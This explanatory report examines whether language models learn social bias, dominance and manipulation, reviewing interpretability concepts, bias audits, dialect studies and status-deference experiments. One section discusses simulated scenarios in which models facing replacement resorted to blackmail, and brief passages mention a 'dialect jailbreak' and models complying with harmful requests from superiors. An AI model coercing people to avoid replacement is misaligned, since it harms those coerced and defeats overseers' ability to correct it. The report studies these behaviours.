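# Can the Bias, Dominance and Manipulation That Language Models Learn Be Decoded?

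## What the claim says and what a language model stores

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers build one by running a learning procedure over an enormous collection of human writing, including web pages, books, news, contracts and arguments between strangers. That writing contains grammar and chemistry, but also prejudice, relations of rank, and techniques for getting people to act against their own interest. One pessimistic view is that models learn bias, dominance and manipulation from us and reproduce them, and that nobody can decode what they have learned.

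This view combines three claims that need different evidence. The first, absorption, is that something in the training text leaves a trace in the model. The second, reproduction, is that the model's behaviour reflects what it absorbed, which anyone who can send questions to a chatbot can begin to test. The third, undecodability, is that researchers cannot currently read the trace, which could change as research advances. A reader may accept the first two claims, for which there is a good deal of evidence, and still doubt the third.

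### Tokens, weights and activations

Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program receives a stretch of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. *Large language models act as if they are part of a group* (Savcisens, 2025) describes the main aim of training as predicting the most probable sequence. The training software compares each prediction with the token that actually followed and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave to that token. For example, if the text reads "the nurse said she" and the program gave "she" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69; at a probability of 0.9, it would be 0.11. The penalty does not measure whether the sentence is true or fair to nurses. The software then slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the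 penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection of text. A large model has billions of weights.

After training, the weights stay fixed. Activations are the numbers the program computes from the weights while processing a particular input. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer calculates something from this vector and adds the result back to it. Part of a layer moves information between positions, so the vector at "she" can come to carry information about "nurse", while another part works on each position separately. The program uses the vector that leaves the last layer to calculate the probabilities for the next token.

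A toy model might have vectors of three numbers instead of thousands. Suppose its average activation is (3, 1, 2) over many sentences about women and (1, 3, 2) over many sentences about men. Subtracting the second average from the first gives (2, −2, 0), a direction along which gender appears to vary. A word's score is found by multiplying its activation by this direction, number by number, and adding the results. If the activation is (4, 1, 5) at "nurse" and (1, 4, 5) at "engineer", the scores are 8 − 2 + 0 = 6 and 2 − 8 + 0 = −6. The point halfway between the two averages scores zero, so in this toy model "nurse" lies on the female side and "engineer" on the male side, although neither word has a gender in English. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) applies the same kind of arithmetic to first names in real models.

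The toy example also shows why no single weight is labelled "prejudice". Gender is spread over two of the three numbers, and both also serve other purposes. A weight of 0.37 in the next layer that multiplies the first number will affect how the model handles nurses, engineers and soup recipes alike. The association also need not come from any single sentence in the training text. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) points out that models learn indirect links as well as direct ones, such as the link between *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae, which writers rarely mention together but which both appear near the word "outnumbered". A model can learn a stereotype the same way, through chains of neighbouring words. The lack of a label proves little about whether a bias can be decoded. A photograph file has no byte labelled "cat",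 but people can recover the cat because they know how the file format works. Researchers are still trying to work out the equivalent format for language models.

### Bias, dominance and manipulation

Social bias here means a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats social groups that the task does not justify. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) presents eight sets of test questions on which a model ought to recognise differences between groups. Four sets are descriptive and have reasonably objective answers, while the other four are normative, so their right answers depend on one's values. A model that treated all groups identically on every question would do badly on these tests. Calling an output biased therefore requires a judgement about the task, which inspecting the model's activations cannot provide.

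Resnik offers a more general definition. A system is biased to the degree that it acts on its prior disposition and ignores the case in front of it. Formally, he takes the system's probabilities for each output before it sees the input, takes them again after, and measures how far apart they are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Bias is the inverse:

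B = 1 / D( P(output | input) ‖ P(output) )

Suppose a model's prior for the pronoun after "nurse" is 0.9 "she" and 0.1 "he", and the input then states that this nurse is a man. If the model moves only to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.044 and the bias is about 22.5. If it moves to 0.05 and 0.95, the divergence is 1.99 and the bias is about 0.5. Resnik stresses that bias in this sense can be harmless, and he adds a second formula for harmful bias. It takes the inverse of the divergence between a system's outputs when it uses everything in the input and its outputs without the information it ought not to use, such as race or sex. As printed in the preprint, this formula seems backwards. A system that ignored race and sex would give the same outputs both ways, so the divergence would be zero and its harmful bias infinite. The divergence without the inverse fits his description better.

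*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) examines BERT, an older type of language model, on sentences that pair a person of stated gender with a profession. Average accuracy was 0.825 when the gender matched the profession's stereotype and 0.437 when it did not. The gap was wider for men, at 0.930 against 0.400. The learned association often outweighed the gender stated in the sentence.

In this report, dominance means patterns of rank, deference and coercion between people or groups that a model represents or enacts. Psychologists often use the word more narrowly. *Prestige and dominance-based hierarchies exist in naturally occurring human groups* follows the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White, who define dominance as influence gained by threat or fear, and prestige as deference that people freely give to the skilled or knowledgeable. The wider definition is convenient because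 an auditor does not know in advance whether a model separates dominance from prestige.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving, pressuring or exploiting a person instead of by giving reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines it a little differently, as the part of persuasion that gets around a person's capacity to reason. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation and coercion as something separate, because coercion restricts the choices themselves. People can also use models to manipulate one another. *Large Language Models as Instruments of Power* (Chaudhary and Penn, 2024) is mostly about advertisers, companies and governments that use models to steer users. When a chatbot pushes a product because its owner told it to, its behavior is evidence about the owner. It is also evidence that the model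 learned manipulation in training only if the techniques it uses came from the training text.

### Having a stereotype and acting on it

Anyone who grows up in a society learns its stereotypes, including those who reject them. Devine (1989), in *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, found that people high and low in prejudice knew the cultural stereotype equally well. She argues that the stereotype comes to mind automatically in both groups, and that less prejudiced people then deliberately inhibit it.

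The distinction is at least as important for models. A model must be able to represent the stereotype of the female nurse to be useful for recognising sexist job advertisements, so finding the association inside it does not prove that it discriminates. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) gives an odd example of this difference. Four models that process both images and text had to choose a gender for workers whose gender was ambiguous in the pictures. For florists, a job that is 66% female in US labour statistics, the models wrote in their reasoning that women typically hold such jobs, but still answered "male" in 82 to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Their answers followed a male default even though the stereotype was available to them.

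The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji describes the opposite case in Social Science Space's *Mahzarin Banaji on Social Cognition* (2026). In early 2023 she and a student asked a GPT model about its implicit biases, and the output was "I am a white male." A month later the same question produced a careful paragraph about training data. Banaji calls the gap between what a model has learned and what it will output "LLM hypocrisy". The anecdote alone doesn't establish such a gap, since models give varying answers to the same question and companies change them without notice. Her group has since run controlled studies, which are better evidence. But Devine's scheme assumes an automatic process and a controlling one, and finding out whether anything inside a model corresponds to them requires examining its activations.

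### Four tests of decoding

"Decoding a bias" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from treating a weaker result as a stronger one. Four tests distinguish these meanings.

Detection means finding out whether something is present. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* reports that when researchers projected first names onto a gender direction in four models, the names' positions agreed with real-world statistics on the gender of people with those names. The models' activations therefore hold information about gender.

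The meaning of a direction is what it represents. In the same experiments, a name's position on the "gender direction" could shift with the occupation mentioned in the sentence. A reading on that direction may therefore reflect the name, the stereotype of the job, or both, and we can't tell which from the label.

Something inside a model counts as a cause if it changes the model's outputs. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) describes a direct way to test this. The researchers identify sets of neurons (single units within a layer) that seem to encode a fairness principle, switch them off, and run the model on questions about affirmative action. If the answers stayed the same, the neurons would only be correlated with the principle.

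Prediction is the hardest because the finding must predict behaviour that nobody has yet seen. Akbulut and colleagues ran a version of this test on behaviour alone. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, they counted manipulative cues in a model's messages and measured whether participants changed their beliefs or actions. How often the cues appeared did not consistently predict how often the influence succeeded, so an auditor who only counted cues would have forecast harm poorly.

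The tests an auditor can run depend on access to the model. A black-box audit uses only inputs and outputs, while a white-box audit also uses the weights or activations. An auditor may not even see all of the inputs. In the Social Science Space interview, Banaji says that chatbots on the public website associated good words with their own names, but the supposedly identical model showed no such preference through the interface for programmers. One of her students found that the website added a hidden line, "you are Chat GPT", to each conversation. Adding that line by hand restored the preference, and a model that was told it was a rival product preferred the rival.

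Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code*, are more hopeful about questioning alone. They gave a model pairs of conference papers, told it which paper in each pair reviewers had scored higher, and had it propose reasons, returning repeatedly to the pairs its earlier reasons did not explain. Twenty hypotheses covered 97% of the pairs. The early ones were about respectable virtues such as theoretical rigour, while later ones were more often about storytelling, which reviewers rewarded in their scores but seldom mentioned in their comments. This is an ingenious way to expose human habits. It is weaker as a way to decode the model, because the hypotheses were fitted to the reviewers' scores and a language model judged whether each one fitted. The procedure does not show that storytelling drives the model's own verdicts.

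### Resnik's argument: harmful and harmless patterns look alike

Resnik argues that absorption follows from what a language model is. A model is good, by definition, to the extent that its probabilities match those of human text. Processes in human heads produce that text, so a program that matches it as closely as current models do has very probably captured much of those processes. They include syntax and everyday physics, but "a lot of what's in people's heads sucks," as he puts it, and they also include racial and gender stereotypes.

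The decisive step concerns the word "nurse". Nurses are healthcare workers by definition. They are also likely to wear blue at work, which just happens to be true, and anyone may use that fact to guess who is a nurse. It also happens to be true that nurses are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but assuming at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit would rightly cause offence. In text, all three facts are only patterns of co-occurrence. "Nurse" appears more often near "hospital" than near "theater", and more often near "she" than "he", and a training procedure that rewards prediction does not require a model to store these facts separately.

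Resnik then argues that later correction, which he compares to squeezing a balloon, cannot repair this. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and software adjusts the weights towards what the raters prefer. Developers also penalise large departures from the old weights, because the model may otherwise produce gibberish that scores well. The correction therefore has to leave most of the learned structure in place, including the harmful parts.

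The claim that models learn associations from text is well supported. Banaji describes how the computer scientist Aylin Caliskan found much the same associations in the statistics of written language that psychologists find in people's reaction times. A causal test requires changing the text and training again. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, training versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on different proportions of toxic and clean text. The versions trained on more toxic text produced more toxic text.

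The same experiment complicates the "nurse" step. As the toxic share rose, the representation of toxicity became less entangled, and detoxifying methods could then remove it with less damage to the model's other abilities. Training on prediction alone had partly separated this harmful regularity from the rest. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a mechanism shared across types of harm, which is consistent with that separation. Neither result covers the party guest in the dress, because abusive language has a recognisable vocabulary, while the association between nurses and women is part of true statements about the workforce.

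The claim also faces an objection in principle. People write about prejudice, and the training text is full of complaints, apologies, court judgments, and novels in which a character assumes a woman is a nurse when she is the surgeon. Predicting what comes next in such passages requires some representation of which inferences people resent, so the penalty on bad predictions does push a model towards learning the norm. Resnik grants that a model can describe the distinction when asked, but he replies that this is no evidence that its underlying representations respect it. He cites work in which models produced flattering words about African Americans while still penalising their dialect. The reply is fair, but it changes the claim. The new claim is that models may make the distinction but fail to apply it, which white-box experiments would have to test.

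Resnik concedes that he has no proof, and he says he is assuming a single general-purpose model trained on a huge, unsystematic sample of text, with no evidence from outside language. Models that process images already do without the last assumption, but the florist example suggests that pictures alone do not solve the problem. An internal marker would count against his claim if it separated the link between "nurse" and "hospital" from the link between "nurse" and "she", and if it were shown to control which link the model uses when it makes a decision about a person.

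### The argument from relational models

Resnik's examples are mostly about traits and groups. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) make a related argument about coercion. They start with simulated scenarios, published by the AI company Anthropic in 2025, in which models facing replacement or conflicting goals resorted to blackmail. They think we should expect this behavior from a program trained on records of how people deal with one another, though many commentators took it for a malfunction.

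They rely on the anthropologist Alan Fiske's relational models theory, which holds that people everywhere organise their relationships with four basic models, alone or in combination. The everyday examples below come from *SocialArena* (2026), a test of social intelligence in language models.

| Relational model | What people go by | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communal Sharing | what they have in common | mother and child |
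| Authority Ranking | rank, with duties in both directions | officer and soldier |
| Equality Matching | even balance, turn-taking | neighbours, carpooling partners |
| Market Pricing | ratios such as prices and wages | landlord and tenant |

On this account, blackmail combines two of these modes. It takes one side's power to impose terms from Authority Ranking, and the exchange of silence for payment from Market Pricing. That makes it an extreme case of a pattern also found in ultimatums, debt traps, unequal treaties and take-it-or-leave-it contracts, and it differs from them only in degree. Most text records cooperation, so a model is cooperative by default. Training on human feedback strengthens that default, but it "primarily reweights" the relational modes and removes none of them. When a scenario combines leverage, high stakes and no way out, the coercive pattern becomes the probable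 continuation.

The paper argues for each of these steps but measures none of them. It does not count the coercive documents in any training collection, although it says that treaties, sanctions and debt restructurings make up a substantial fraction of political and economic text. It also includes no experiment on a model. The claim about reweighting has some outside support from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), which traces differences in the values of finished models to their original training.

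The theory fits the argument less well than Sornette and colleagues suggest. Authority Ranking requires a hierarchy that both sides accept and in which superiors owe care to those below them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relational Models Theory* states that brute coercive manipulation is not Authority Ranking and falls outside social relations proper. Sornette made a similar distinction in 2015, when he and Favre derived six categories of relationship from the possible patterns of action between two people in *A Generic Model of Dyadic Social Relationships*. They matched four of the categories to Fiske's models and used another for "asocial" dealings such as armed robbery and pillage, in which one person exploits another as a means. The 2026 paper cites this derivation in support of the four models but does not mention the asocial category.

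How the 2015 scheme classifies blackmail seems to depend on whether keeping silent counts as doing something. If it does, the victim pays and the blackmailer provides a service, which is the same pattern as a subordinate paying a superior for protection. If it does not, one party only takes, as in pillage. The formal scheme therefore makes the continuum somewhat plausible, but only on one of these readings. Evidence from human groups tends to count against the continuum. According to *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression*, studies that measure both dominance and prestige with adequate care reliably find them distinct. The four models are also less secure than the phrase "universal interaction grammars" implies. *Relational models theory*, a validation study, notes that earlier analyses of the standard questionnaire found a poor fit to four factors, and tries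 to improve that fit.

Much of the argument does not depend on Fiske's theory. Human text contains plenty of threats and extortion, a model that predicts text well must represent them, and there is little reason to expect feedback on polite conversation to remove those representations. The continuum does depend on the theory, as does the claim that nobody can remove coercion without badly distorting a model's whole picture of social life. Researchers could test this by erasing what a model represents about blackmail. If the model still negotiated rents and salaries as competently as before, that would be evidence against the continuum.

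The blackmail may instead come from fiction, which contains many stories about how an AI behaves under threat, the situation in these scenarios. Training otherwise identical models with and without those stories, much as Li and colleagues varied toxic text, would help show whether models learned it from fiction or from treaties. The relational account fits both cooperation and coercion, so it cannot be tested by prediction until someone specifies in advance which pressures should tip a model from cooperation into coercion.

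## Testing behaviour for bias, dominance and manipulation

Whether models reproduce bias, dominance and manipulation is the easiest part of the pessimistic view to check, but choosing the right questions is hard. Few chatbots will now agree that women are bad at science, so asking directly reveals little. The 2025 survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* sorts the indirect methods into word association, text generation and decision-making. Most of them involve changing one detail about a person, keeping everything else fixed, and checking whether the output changes.

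### Paired prompts

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model favours job applicants with typically white American names. She writes 1,000 short applications and makes two copies of each, identical except that one comes from Emily and the other from Lakisha. She asks the model whether to interview each applicant. The model gives both copies the same answer in 960 pairs. It recommends interviewing only Emily in 28 pairs and only Lakisha in 12.

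The gap is (28 − 12) / 1,000, or 1.6 percentage points. To see whether chance could explain it, she sets aside the 960 pairs in which the name made no difference. If names had no effect, the other 40 should split roughly evenly, like 40 coin tosses. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no answers, measures how far they depart from an even split:

(28 − 12)² / (28 + 12) = 256 / 40 = 6.4

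Chance produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and 6.4 or more about 1% of the time, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the name matters.

The test is sensitive because the applications are paired. If she had instead sent 1,000 applications from Emily and 1,000 different ones from Lakisha, and the model had invited about half of each, the gap would have had a standard error of 2.2 points, and a gap of 1.6 points could not have been distinguished from chance. Chatbots' answers also vary randomly, but in a paired test the random flips go in both directions equally often, so they add noise without favouring either name.

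However, statistical significance doesn't measure how large a gap is. A gap of 1.6 percentage points is small for one applicant but amounts to 16,000 interviews in a million applications. An auditor who repeats the test for 20 groups should expect one false alarm at the 5% level. The name Lakisha may also suggest an age or a social class as well as a race, and the auditor can't tell from the test which of these the model responded to.

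Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, applied name swapping at a scale of 1.9 billion data points, across several languages, tasks and types of named entity. They used artificial sentences after checking that these reproduced the bias patterns found in natural text. Instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, reduced bias, but larger models were more biased. Prompting in Chinese or Russian did not remove a preference for entities aligned with the West.

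### Word association

Psychologists often measure bias in people with the Implicit Association Test, in which participants sort words into categories as fast as they can. If someone sorts faster when "women" shares a key with "family" than with "career", psychologists infer that the person links women more strongly with family. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the test for chatbots by measuring their choices instead of their speed. The prompt gives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a shuffled list of words, half about weddings and half about offices. The model has to write one of the names after each word.

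The score is the share of wedding words that went to Julia, plus the share of office words that went to Ben, minus 1. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias. If Julia gets 3 of the 7 wedding words and Ben gets 6 of the 7 office words, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29. The formula printed in the preprint instead divides by the number of words each name received, which would give 0.35 here. The version above matches the preprint's worked example. It also gives a score of zero when a model writes "Julia" after every word, whereas the printed formula would divide by zero.

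GPT-4 had looked nearly unbiased on older tests. For example, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time when a question gave too little information to answer. But on the association test it scored 1, giving all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black". Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 on 21 stereotypes and reported bias on 19. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, put the figure at 15, counting stereotypes with significant bias in the expected direction. Larger models tended to score higher.

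Bai and colleagues added a second test to see whether biased associations carry over into decisions. The model first writes short profiles of two people and then divides two roles between them. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the white candidate for an executive's. The models refused in about 20% of these tests. Bias was weaker in decisions than in associations and did not grow with model size. A model's association scores still predicted its decisions better than older measures based on word vectors did. The decision test is designed to detect even a slight preference, because its scenarios match the stereotypes and giving one person the better job means giving the other the worse one. It doesn't measure how often that preference would matter if the two candidates applied separately.

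Psychologists have long disputed what association tests measure. Apsel and Jones explain that the traditional view is that the tests reveal attitudes people are unwilling or unable to report. A newer view is that they mostly record which things go together in a person's surroundings, whatever that person believes. The newer view fits language models well, since their training consists of learning which things go together. But on that view, a high score shows that a model has absorbed associations from its training data, and is only weak evidence of how the model will treat anyone.

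The choice of words also affects the measured bias. "Black" and "white" have meanings unrelated to race, as in "black mood". When Bai and colleagues used African and Arab names instead, the bias shrank but did not disappear, and they found none for Asian or Hispanic names. Some of GPT-4's perfect score is therefore probably due to the other meanings of the colour words.

### The effect of step-by-step reasoning

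Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones ran the association test with and without such reasoning on the 15 stereotypes, 50 times each.

| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude and Gemini rows are the cleanest comparisons, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The GPT row compares two different models, and for Llama they asked the model to think step by step.

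A second experiment helps to explain the drop. It used words that have a neutral meaning but tend to appear near bad or good ones, as "cause" does near "damage" and "illness", and "restore" does near "peace" and "health". People rate such words as neutral but associate them with bad or good things on indirect tests. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in the models, so it doesn't seem to weaken learned associations in general. The results by topic fit this. Reasoning had its largest effect on the notorious link between race and guilt, and almost none on skin tone and weight, where words like "light" and "fat" have many innocent uses.

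Reasoning may let a model notice a stereotype and correct for it, much as Devine proposed for people low in prejudice. Or the model may recognise the test. Textbooks and newspapers have described the Implicit Association Test for decades, and a list that mixes Julia, Ben, weddings and offices looks a lot like it. A model that identified the test while reasoning could give the approved answer without treating Julia and Ben any more equally elsewhere. Apsel and Jones's scores are consistent with both explanations. A better check would be to give the same models a task that tests for the same stereotype but looks like ordinary office work.

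### The same message in two dialects

In the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, listeners judge the character of speakers from recordings in different dialects or languages. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues applied it to language models with texts in African American English and Standard American English. They prompted the models to describe a person who says a given text, and compared the probabilities of different adjectives. The models associated the African American English texts with more negative adjectives, such as "dirty" and "lazy". *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the models also assigned speakers of these texts less prestigious jobs and gave harsher criminal-justice judgments about them.

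When Hofmann and colleagues named the race outright, the same models produced comparatively favourable stereotypes. The newer models, which developers had trained with human feedback, showed an especially wide gap between how they described Black people and how they judged people who sounded Black. The training had apparently changed only the descriptions.

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models show more dialect bias when they compare texts, as they might when ranking candidates. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a version that annotators had rewritten in standard English. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model scored both versions from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, first separately and then side by side. The researchers measured bias with Cohen's d, the average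 difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

When rating one tweet at a time, all three models scored the standard versions higher on articulation, with d between 0.59 and 0.69, while differences in determination were negligible. Showing the tweets side by side increased most of the gaps, and DeepSeek-V3's rose by 52% on average. Telling the models which dialect each tweet was in widened the side-by-side gaps further for DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found the opposite when they named race. The side-by-side effect was less consistent in other versions of Llama.

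The models rated the tweets, not the people who wrote them, so these scores need careful interpretation. Rating a slangy tweet as unsophisticated is partly a judgement about register, and a human editor might agree, but it is harder to justify rating the tweet as less intelligent than a sentence with the same meaning.

Ullasci and colleagues ran a small replication that included a more recent model, Claude Haiku 4.5. They wrote 15 pairs of sentences, one in standard English and one in African American English, and had each model pick three adjectives for the writer from a list of six. Claude Haiku chose "lazy" for 3 of the standard sentences and 10 of the African American English ones, and "intelligent" for 14 of the standard sentences and 7 of the others. Asked whether the writer was a software engineer or a janitor, it chose janitor for 14 of the 15 African American English sentences but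 split the standard ones 8 to 7. Phi-4 Mini, a smaller model, showed much less difference. Ullasci and colleagues call the work exploratory, and some of the pairs differ in more than dialect. For example, "I am exhausted" is more polite than "I be tired as hell".

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared how language models respond to a user's dialect and to a user's stated identity. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, to complete 2,219 sentence openings on gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean man working as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no identity but wrote the request in African American English, Singapore English or standard English.

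Gemma was the only model that failed to do the task. In 1,705 of its 1,743 failures, it evaded the request, for example by asking for the full prompt, rather than refusing outright. It was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail this way when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be white. The comparison is clean because the two prompts differ by one word.

Haq and Saldías also report a "dialect jailbreak", in which writing in dialect makes these failures nearly vanish. For African American English, the improvement seems to come from leaving out the user's stated identity, not from the dialect. Out of roughly 2,200 responses in each condition, Gemma evaded 630 requests from users who said they were Black, 116 in African American English, and 95 in standard English with no stated identity. It evaded only 16 in Singapore English, but the study used a single phrasing of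 the request for each dialect, so the wording may explain the difference.

Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect, while Haq and Saldías named the user's race, so neither study repeats the original contrast exactly. Together they make it unsafe to assume that a model always behaves best when given an explicit label.

### An audit of antisemitism in open models

A model that refuses to complete a hateful sentence may still assign some completions much higher probabilities than others. Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?*, measured those probabilities directly. This requires more access than a chat window gives, but not access to activations.

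Dutta and colleagues collected 1,000 hostile sentences, replaced the target group with a blank, and calculated how strongly the descriptive words in each sentence pointed to each group. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. Suppose a sentence has two descriptive words. With both words hidden, the model gives a group's name a probability of 0.10. With only the first word visible it gives 0.14, with only the second 0.12, and with both 0.30. The first word adds 0.04 when revealed first and 0.18 when revealed second, so its share is the average, 0.11. The second word's share is 0.09, and the two shares add up to the total rise of 0.20. The researchers averaged such values over the descriptive words, converted them into shares for each group, and measured how far the shares were from equal.

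The tests covered Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Jews were among the three groups with the highest bias scores in four of the five models. Llama 3 was the least biased overall. Gemma 2 showed sharply more antisemitic and anti-Muslim bias than the older Gemma, so a newer version isn't necessarily less biased. The models ranked in the same order on two separate sets of sentences.

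It is unclear whether this measures prejudice or knowledge of prejudice. To check that their method worked, Dutta and colleagues showed that the word "Holocaust" pointed to Jews, which is correct. Any reader who knows the history of antisemitism would also connect "control the world" with Jews. The sentence sets were balanced across the targeted groups, so a model that always recovered the original target would not single out Jews. But if antisemitic slurs are more distinctive than, say, slurs against immigrants, a well-informed model will identify their target more confidently, and that alone would raise the score. A stronger test would use sentences written about other groups and count how often the model assigned them to Jews.

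### Everyday decisions and newer models

The most recent evidence comes from *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026), which looked beyond hiring and crime. The researchers had GPT-5.4 turn a US government survey of how Americans spend their time into small dilemmas, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. The model then played 20 different characters from each race, gender identity or political group, and each character chose between two actions.

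The search produced 506 dilemmas in which the groups chose differently. Some habits recurred across unrelated situations. Very conservative characters preferred to do things offline, and non-binary characters preferred privacy. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online form, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters.

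The researchers were searching for cases of bias, so the 506 they found don't show how common it is. They tried 804 combinations of activity and social category and could rewrite a failed dilemma up to three times. With four attempts at the 5% significance level, up to 150 of the 804 would succeed by chance even if GPT-5.4 had no biases. The actual total is far higher, but an unknown number of the cases are probably flukes. Playing a character is also different from serving a customer. If very conservative Americans do prefer paper forms, a simulation that reflects this may be accurate, but an assistant that withholds the online form from a conservative user is making an unwarranted assumption.

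Alexander and colleagues also asked 500 people which cases most deserved review, but human judgement doesn't settle the matter because people disagree. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to sound an alarm on meeting a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, but another thought it was realistic.

The bias findings therefore apply unevenly to current models. Group stereotypes in role-play appear in models as recent as GPT-5.4. The association results extend to models from 2025, though reasoning, which companies increasingly switch on by default, greatly reduces the scores of some of them. The dialect findings mostly concern small or older models, and those on antisemitism concern models from 2023 and 2024 with at most nine billion weights, so it is unclear whether either set of findings holds for current models.

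### Status, deference and unequal conversations

Researchers usually test for dominance by giving models a rank and observing how they interact. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) adapts a classic sociological experiment from 1972. Two models each read the same film review and rate how positive it is, from 0 to 1. They learn each other's status, see both ratings, and may then change their own. A model counts as deferring if it moves its rating towards its partner's. Barkett ran about 500 trials in each condition.

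| First and second model | Status given to each | First defers | Second defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy of itself | equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and a copy of itself | senior, junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5 | equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5 | senior, junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5 | junior, senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

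Barkett summarises the effects with Cohen's h, which measures the distance between two percentages. Calling one copy of GPT-4.1-nano a junior trainee and the other a senior expert raised the junior's deference from 44.1% to 59.2%, an effect of 0.30. The effect of capability was 0.71, based on deference of 77.9% for GPT-3.5, the weaker model, and 44.1% for a copy of GPT-4.1-nano when the models had equal status. Barkett concludes that capability matters more than status.

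The status effect is convincing, but the capability effect isn't. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1-nano differ in much more than capability. More importantly, the stronger model deferred to the weaker one 75.7% of the time and the weaker to the stronger 77.9%, which is little sign of a hierarchy. A simpler explanation is that two different models disagree more often, and so have more chances to defer, than two copies of one model, which often start with the same rating. GPT-3.5 also deferred at much the same rate whatever its rank. Barkett interprets this as an implicit understanding of who is more capable, but it may mean that GPT-3.5 ignored the labels.

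The status effect is also probably not dominance in the psychologists' sense, since nobody in the experiment threatens anyone. A senior expert has a claim to know better, so deferring to one looks like a response to prestige.

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, looked for subtler signs of rank. They had six models, including GPT-5, play both sides of conversations between unequal partners, such as a principal and a teacher or a bishop and a priest. Among people, leaders tend to use "we" more and "I" less than those they lead. Four of the six models reproduced this pattern, GPT-4.1 most strongly. "I" and similar words made up 2.32% of what its low-status characters said and 1.66% of what its high-status characters said, while "we" and similar words made up 2.94% and 3.66%.

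People of lower rank also tend to adapt their style to their superiors. To measure this, Vijjini and colleagues recorded how often each role uses eight kinds of word, such as articles and prepositions, when talking to others in the same role. If pronouns make up 1% of what principals say to one another and 4% of what teachers do, a principal who moves closer to 4% when talking to a teacher is coordinating. The score is how many of the eight kinds of word shift this way.

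The open models scored between 6 and 7.1 for both ranks. The lower rank coordinated slightly more, but not significantly. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored about 4, the score expected if a coin toss decided each word type. The models therefore reproduced the effect of rank on pronoun use better than its effect on imitation.

High-status speakers also persuaded their partners more often, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points depending on the model. With GPT-5, high-status speakers succeeded 18.2% of the time and low-status ones 15.7%. GPT-5's characters also complied with 7.4% of harmful requests from a superior and 5.2% of those from a subordinate. Another GPT-5 model judged the outcomes, and people agreed with it in 80 to 83% of the cases they checked, which is rather low agreement for measuring gaps this small. In most comparisons of large and small models from the same family, the larger one showed smaller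 gaps. Training on human preferences made no significant difference, which suggests that the models had acquired these patterns earlier.

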